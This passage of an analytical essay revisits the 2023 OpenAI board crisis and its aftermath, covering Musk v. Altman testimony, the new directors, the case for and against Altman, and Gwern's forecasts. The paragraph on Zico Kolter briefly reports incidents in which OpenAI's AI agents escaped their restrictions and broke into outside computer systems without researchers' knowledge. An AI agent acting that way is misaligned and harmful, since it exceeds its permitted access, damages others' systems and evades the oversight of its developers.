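He admitted that some of this was hindsight. The last reason depends least on hindsight, because the directors knew these things at the time and could have fixed some of them before they acted. The point about equity is more doubtful, because having no stake gave Altman less to lose by putting OpenAI at risk but also less to fight for.

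Altman says that he was going to accept the firing and that other people drew him back in. Mowshowitz counters with The New Yorker's account, which reported that Altman flew home to San Francisco the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Altman also told the magazine that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. If his version is nevertheless right, the directors misjudged his staff and investors more than they misjudged him.

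### What the witnesses said under oath

Sutskever's deposition in Musk's case became public in autumn 2025. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Departures from the board ended that majority. He confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against each other. Murati was his source for at least one of the memo's examples.

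Sutskever testified in May 2026 that other directors had asked him to prepare his report, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). His lawyer may have meant this in 2024, in which case the denial that Gwern mocked was narrowly accurate. The directors relied partly on the report when they voted 4–0 to fire Altman. Sutskever said he changed sides days later because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

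The court also heard recorded testimony from Murati, who had since left OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was at times deceptive with her and others and had undermined her in her job. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Her complaints closely resemble the ones in the Times, and her opposition to the firing matches her 2024 message. Mowshowitz was mostly right that the two accounts could both be true.

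McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described lies, resistance to oversight, concerns from senior leaders and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour. Her testimony fits one of Mowshowitz's better guesses from 2023, that the board had many small examples and no damning one. The New Yorker found the same pattern in the private documents of Sutskever and of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

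Altman denied the charge on the stand, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he blamed the conflict partly on "misunderstandings". He said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations and called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". The verdict did not settle whether he had been honest.

The testimony gives less support to Mowshowitz's claim that Altman started the fight. Sutskever wanted Altman gone long before Toner published her paper in October 2023, and was waiting for the votes. Altman may still have tried to force Toner out by misrepresenting McCauley's views, but that would have been one move in a conflict already under way. In his post on the deposition, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (November 2025), Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever and Murati moved against Altman for very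 good reasons, "combined with Altman's attempt to use lying to oust Helen Toner". He gives the two executives a much larger role there than he did in March 2024, when he doubted that the Times' story could be the central one. His narrower doubt has held up better, since the reported testimony does not suggest that the directors fired Altman mainly to stop the two from leaving.

In the same post, Mowshowitz blames Murati for refusing to support the directors "after setting things in motion". He argues that if the directors and the two executives had explained themselves from the start, the firing would have worked and Murati could have become chief executive. This criticism is harsh if, as she later testified, she never wanted Altman removed. Toner has also disputed part of Sutskever's testimony, saying that his account of a brief discussion about a possible merger was untrue.

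Mowshowitz also took the deposition as confirmation that the firing was mostly about "ordinary business issues" and not about AI safety. Most of the testimony does concern honesty and management, but some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety checks. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. He also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the committee's approval. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified to a similar concern about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. In his report, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI.

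The phrase "ordinary business issues" is therefore too mild, and WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not drive the decision now looks too simple. The directors may not have thought that any particular product was dangerous, but they could not oversee safety if they couldn't trust what Altman told them about it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, made much the same argument to the jury. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. According to the Mendocino Voice, Schizer answered that a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

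## The new board and the case for and against Altman

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review, appointed three outside directors and gave Altman back his board seat. From then on, judging what Altman told the board fell largely to people new to OpenAI.

Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who ran product development at the biotechnology company Genentech. She later led the University of California, San Francisco, and then the Gates Foundation. Nicole Seligman is a lawyer who advised President Bill Clinton and became general counsel of Sony. Fidji Simo had run the Facebook app and was chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. These three, Altman, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo made up the seven-member board.

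OpenAI (2024) said it chose the new members for their experience leading global organisations and handling complex regulation, and for their backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance. Taylor said they would help the board oversee OpenAI's growth and keep it to its mission. The biographies in the announcement mention no research on AI or work on its risks.

### What a board is for

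Mowshowitz did not recognise any of the three names. He looked them up, asked several AI models and his Twitter followers about them, and concluded, "It is not good news."

Mowshowitz argued that a board exists to control the company, which means deciding whether to fire the chief executive and choosing who sits on the board next. Companies like to appoint directors who bring prestige and connections, which he considered a trap. He thought OpenAI's failure to understand the board's purpose had helped cause the crisis of November 2023, and that the company might be repeating the mistake.

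Mowshowitz thought the new board had gained credibility with outsiders, which the prior board badly lacked, and legal skill, mainly from Seligman. But it had lost Sutskever and Brockman, who understood the technology, and Toner, who had studied its risks. He thought nobody left on the board could check Altman's technical claims or risk assessments, though D'Angelo perhaps came closest. He also knew of no member who would raise concerns about existential risk. He expected these busy people to let Altman do what he wanted in normal times. Altman had won, but Mowshowitz thought the board would be hard to predict in a crisis, because its members owed Altman nothing and would struggle to work out for themselves what was going on.

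This is a good argument about the three newcomers, but it understates Taylor's technical expertise. He was a computer scientist who had been Facebook's chief technology officer and had just launched a company selling AI customer-service agents, though that work is quite different from training the most advanced models. Later in March, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the board needed some technical experts but that it would be a mistake to think only technical understanding mattered.

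Expertise also has limits as a safeguard. The later allegations about GPT-4 concern which safety approvals Altman told the directors he had. A machine learning professor might also have believed a false answer, but would at least have known which documents to ask for.

Part-time directors also have little time to learn. When OpenAI added another director without a background in AI that June, a LessWrong reader worried that if engineers thought a new system was unsafe, the board wouldn't be able to follow the arguments and would have to decide whom to trust. Someone suggested that directors could catch up in a year by studying 15 hours a week. Another reader pointed out that, according to OpenAI's tax filings up to about 2022, its outside directors worked roughly one to three hours a week.

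Mowshowitz conceded that neither Microsoft nor any other investor had gained a voting seat, and that Altman did not obviously control the board, since the new directors had no known close ties to him. They had said nothing about existential risk, but he thought they might take it seriously, because most people worry about it once someone raises it. He also guessed, with very little to go on beyond their careers, that they might clash with Altman over "AI Ethics", meaning the technology's social effects.

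Gwern was less generous and bet that at least one of the three had a hidden connection to Altman. Gwern's leading candidate was Simo, because in 2012 Instacart had gone through Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman later ran. That link is thin, since Simo joined Instacart years afterwards. But in 2025 she went to work for Altman as OpenAI's CEO of Applications, in effect the company's number two, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). She went on medical leave in April 2026 and became a part-time adviser in July. The job is awkward for anyone who had counted on her as an independent check on Altman, though it doesn't show that she was close to him in March 2024.

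Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement with many members who fear existential risk, were more interested in how their side had lost. One reader checked the new directors and found no significant ties to the movement, though Desmond-Hellmann had said some positive things about it. Others discussed a $30 million grant through which the movement's largest funder had once gained a seat on OpenAI's board, and concluded that the arrangement was over.

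One reader asked what had gone wrong and whether Anthropic could still learn from it. The first person to reply saw no clear mistake and thought people had handled a difficult situation as well as they could. Others strongly disagreed and thought the prior board's silence had been a disaster. One of them blamed it on directors who were out of their depth and did whatever their lawyers told them. Mowshowitz likewise concluded that people should not hide behind their lawyers.

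### The case against Altman

Mowshowitz opened his case with a post by Jeffrey Ladish, an AI security researcher. Ladish wrote that he rather liked Altman but did not trust him to lead an AGI project. He said he knew people who had worked with Altman, and that Altman lied to people and schemed to outmanoeuvre colleagues. Mowshowitz shared the concern and described Altman as someone "whose highest stats are political maneuvering and deception". The evidence was second-hand, and Altman has since denied under oath that he tried to deceive the board.

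More such evidence came out later. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, repeats the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". By the same account, Sutskever did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

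Mowshowitz's most serious specific charge was the one from November, that Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another. He still believed it and expected the behaviour to continue. He argued that if people around Altman could not rely on what Altman told them, they might fail to raise or handle a serious safety problem even when Altman wanted to be careful. He did not trust the new whistleblower hotline to make up for that.

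Mowshowitz next criticized Altman for reportedly wanting to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip factories and the electricity to run the chips. OpenAI had earlier argued for building AGI soon, partly to avoid an overhang, in which powerful chips pile up before anyone knows how to build AGI. Whoever then works it out can run it on all of them at once, and the change will be sudden. Starting early, while chips are scarce, should make the change more gradual. Mowshowitz objected that nobody can honestly use this argument for speed while trying to make chips far more plentiful.

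The argument's main attraction was a slower, more manageable transition. A defender could answer that an overhang consists of unused chips and that OpenAI would use the new ones as they arrived, but that answer gives up the slower transition. Altman told Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion. The figure matters less than whether OpenAI is expanding its computing power, and it has since committed to an enormous expansion.

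A smaller concern was that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, although he held no equity in OpenAI itself. Mowshowitz called this "at least rather suspicious". OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. It transferred control to another manager at the end of March 2024, which removed the problem but did not explain why it had lasted so long.

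Altman's defenders pointed to the staff letter. Mowshowitz gave it little weight as evidence about Altman's character, because employees lost nothing by signing and might have faced consequences if they refused.

### The case for him

Mowshowitz also liked Altman. He admired Altman's writing and his investments in medicine and nuclear fusion. He thought Altman had engaged seriously with the arguments about existential risk, even where the two disagreed, and was trying to achieve what he believed to be good. He added that many people in such positions do not come close to that standard.

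Mowshowitz called Altman "above replacement", a term from baseball statistics for a player who is better than whoever the team could easily get instead. He said he would take Altman "in a heartbeat" over the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French AI company Mistral. He would have replaced Altman with Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive in November 2023, if OpenAI could have kept all its other staff, but he did not think that was possible.

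The comparison favours Altman more than it may seem to, because Mowshowitz left out Anthropic, the rival whose leaders worried most openly about the same risks. It also concerns only who should run OpenAI, so a reader could accept everything Mowshowitz said in Altman's favour and still want a board able to fire Altman. Mowshowitz himself wrote that he had "even stronger concerns" about the lack of proper oversight than about Altman's character.

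### An expert and a safety advocate

OpenAI had planned a board of nine, so at least two seats were still open. Mowshowitz wanted one to go to a technical expert from outside the company and another to a clear advocate for safety. He also wondered how many would go to allies of Altman such as Brockman.

The first appointment, Paul Nakasone, met neither wish. He joined in June 2024 and is a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. He knew a great deal about cybersecurity, which matters for a company whose models others may try to steal, but he was not an AI researcher. Zico Kolter, who joined that August, was the kind of technical expert Mowshowitz had wanted in March. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had helped discover automated ways to break chatbots' safeguards.

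Kolter now chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. That is a stronger formal check than any Mowshowitz could point to in March 2024, but it is harder to see how the committee uses this power. InternetUA reported in September 2026 that Kolter had not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge.

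Two and a half years later, in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed a safety advocate, Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback. He also works on AI standards for the US government, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Christiano is about as clear an advocate as Mowshowitz could have asked for. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He says these numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He writes that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety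 practices.

Since the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards with mostly the same members, one for the nonprofit Foundation and one for the company it controls, which Altman runs. Kolter and Christiano are two of the eleven members of the Foundation's board, but they are only observers on the company's board and cannot vote there. According to OpenAI, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, so the two men's votes still count towards the decisions Mowshowitz cared about most.

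### Sutskever, Murati and GPT-5

Sutskever, whose future at OpenAI was still unclear in March, left on 14 May 2024 and started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month. Mowshowitz considered this the second-best outcome, after a return to the Superalignment team.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned at the same time and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI then disbanded the team. For someone who had cared about Sutskever's position mainly because of the team's work, losing the whole team was a much worse sign than months of silence about him.

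Mowshowitz thought that what happened to Murati would be the strongest sign of what Altman believed she had done in 2023. In March 2024 she seemed to be fine, and Altman thanked her publicly. On 25 September she announced that she was leaving, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and she later founded an AI company. Her departure is weak evidence of what Altman thought, because she presented the decision as her own. People with her experience could raise a great deal of money at the time, so she had good reasons to leave even if he bore no grudge.

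Mowshowitz's last test was whether OpenAI would rush out GPT-5 within a few months, without the kind of testing GPT-4 had received, now that Google's and Anthropic's models were roughly level with GPT-4. OpenAI passed, since GPT-5 did not appear until 7 August 2025, seventeen months later.

GPT-4o makes the pass harder to justify. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and the Washington Post reported in July that the company had squeezed safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than the model Mowshowitz had in mind, so a shorter test is easier to defend. Still, he was worried about whether competition would cut into testing, and by the Post's account it did.

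### Gwern's forecasts

Gwern had put numbers on similar questions just before OpenAI announced the new board, and Mowshowitz reprinted them.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Altman still chief executive on 1 June 2024 | 85% | Yes |
| Altman on the new board | 60% | Yes, on 8 March 2024 |
| Sutskever gone or clearly diminished by the end of 2024 | 90% | Yes, left in May |
| Murati gone or clearly diminished by the end of 2024 | 75% | Yes, left in September |
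| Full WilmerHale report not released | 85% | Correct, though no written report seems to have existed |
| Serious efforts to build chip factories continue | 75% | Unclear |
| Microsoft's observer seat becomes a voting seat | 25% | No, Microsoft gave the seat up in July 2024 |

The chip forecast is hard to score, though a strict reader would count it as a miss. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had shelved its plans for factories because of the cost and time, but the company kept designing its own chips for others to manufacture.

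Gwern was on the right side of 50% for the other six. If these events had been independent, the chance of this at Gwern's own odds was about 22%, so the result is good but not astonishing. They were not really independent, because most of the predictions follow from one judgement, that Altman had won, which Gwern correctly made before the official announcement. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the 85% for Altman keeping his job, saying he would have given the same odds when the investigation began.

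Gwern also predicted, without giving a probability, that Altman would next try to reduce his dependence on Microsoft's computers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a data centre project with SoftBank and Oracle, and Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing.

Gwern's boldest prediction was that loyalists would gradually replace the independent directors until Altman had a majority that could survive one or two defections. The board's membership gives little support for this. Brockman has not returned, and five of the seven directors from March 2024 remain, including D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. Simo has left, and Summers resigned in November 2025 after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were published.

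Three of the six directors appointed after March 2024 come from finance. OpenAI appointed Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs an infrastructure investment firm and is a senior executive at BlackRock (OpenAI, 2025). In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027. These appointments fit Mowshowitz's description of a board turning towards traditional corporate concerns better than Gwern's picture of a board full of loyalists.

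As of late 2026, OpenAI lists eleven directors: Taylor (still the chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano. They and their predecessors have largely let Altman run OpenAI as he wants, as Mowshowitz expected. The board unanimously approved the terms of the 2025 restructuring, which ended the caps on investors' profits. The directors may simply have agreed with the plan, which followed about a year of talks with two attorneys general. No public crisis since 2023 has forced the board to choose between Altman and the mission, so it is unknown whether this board would fire him.
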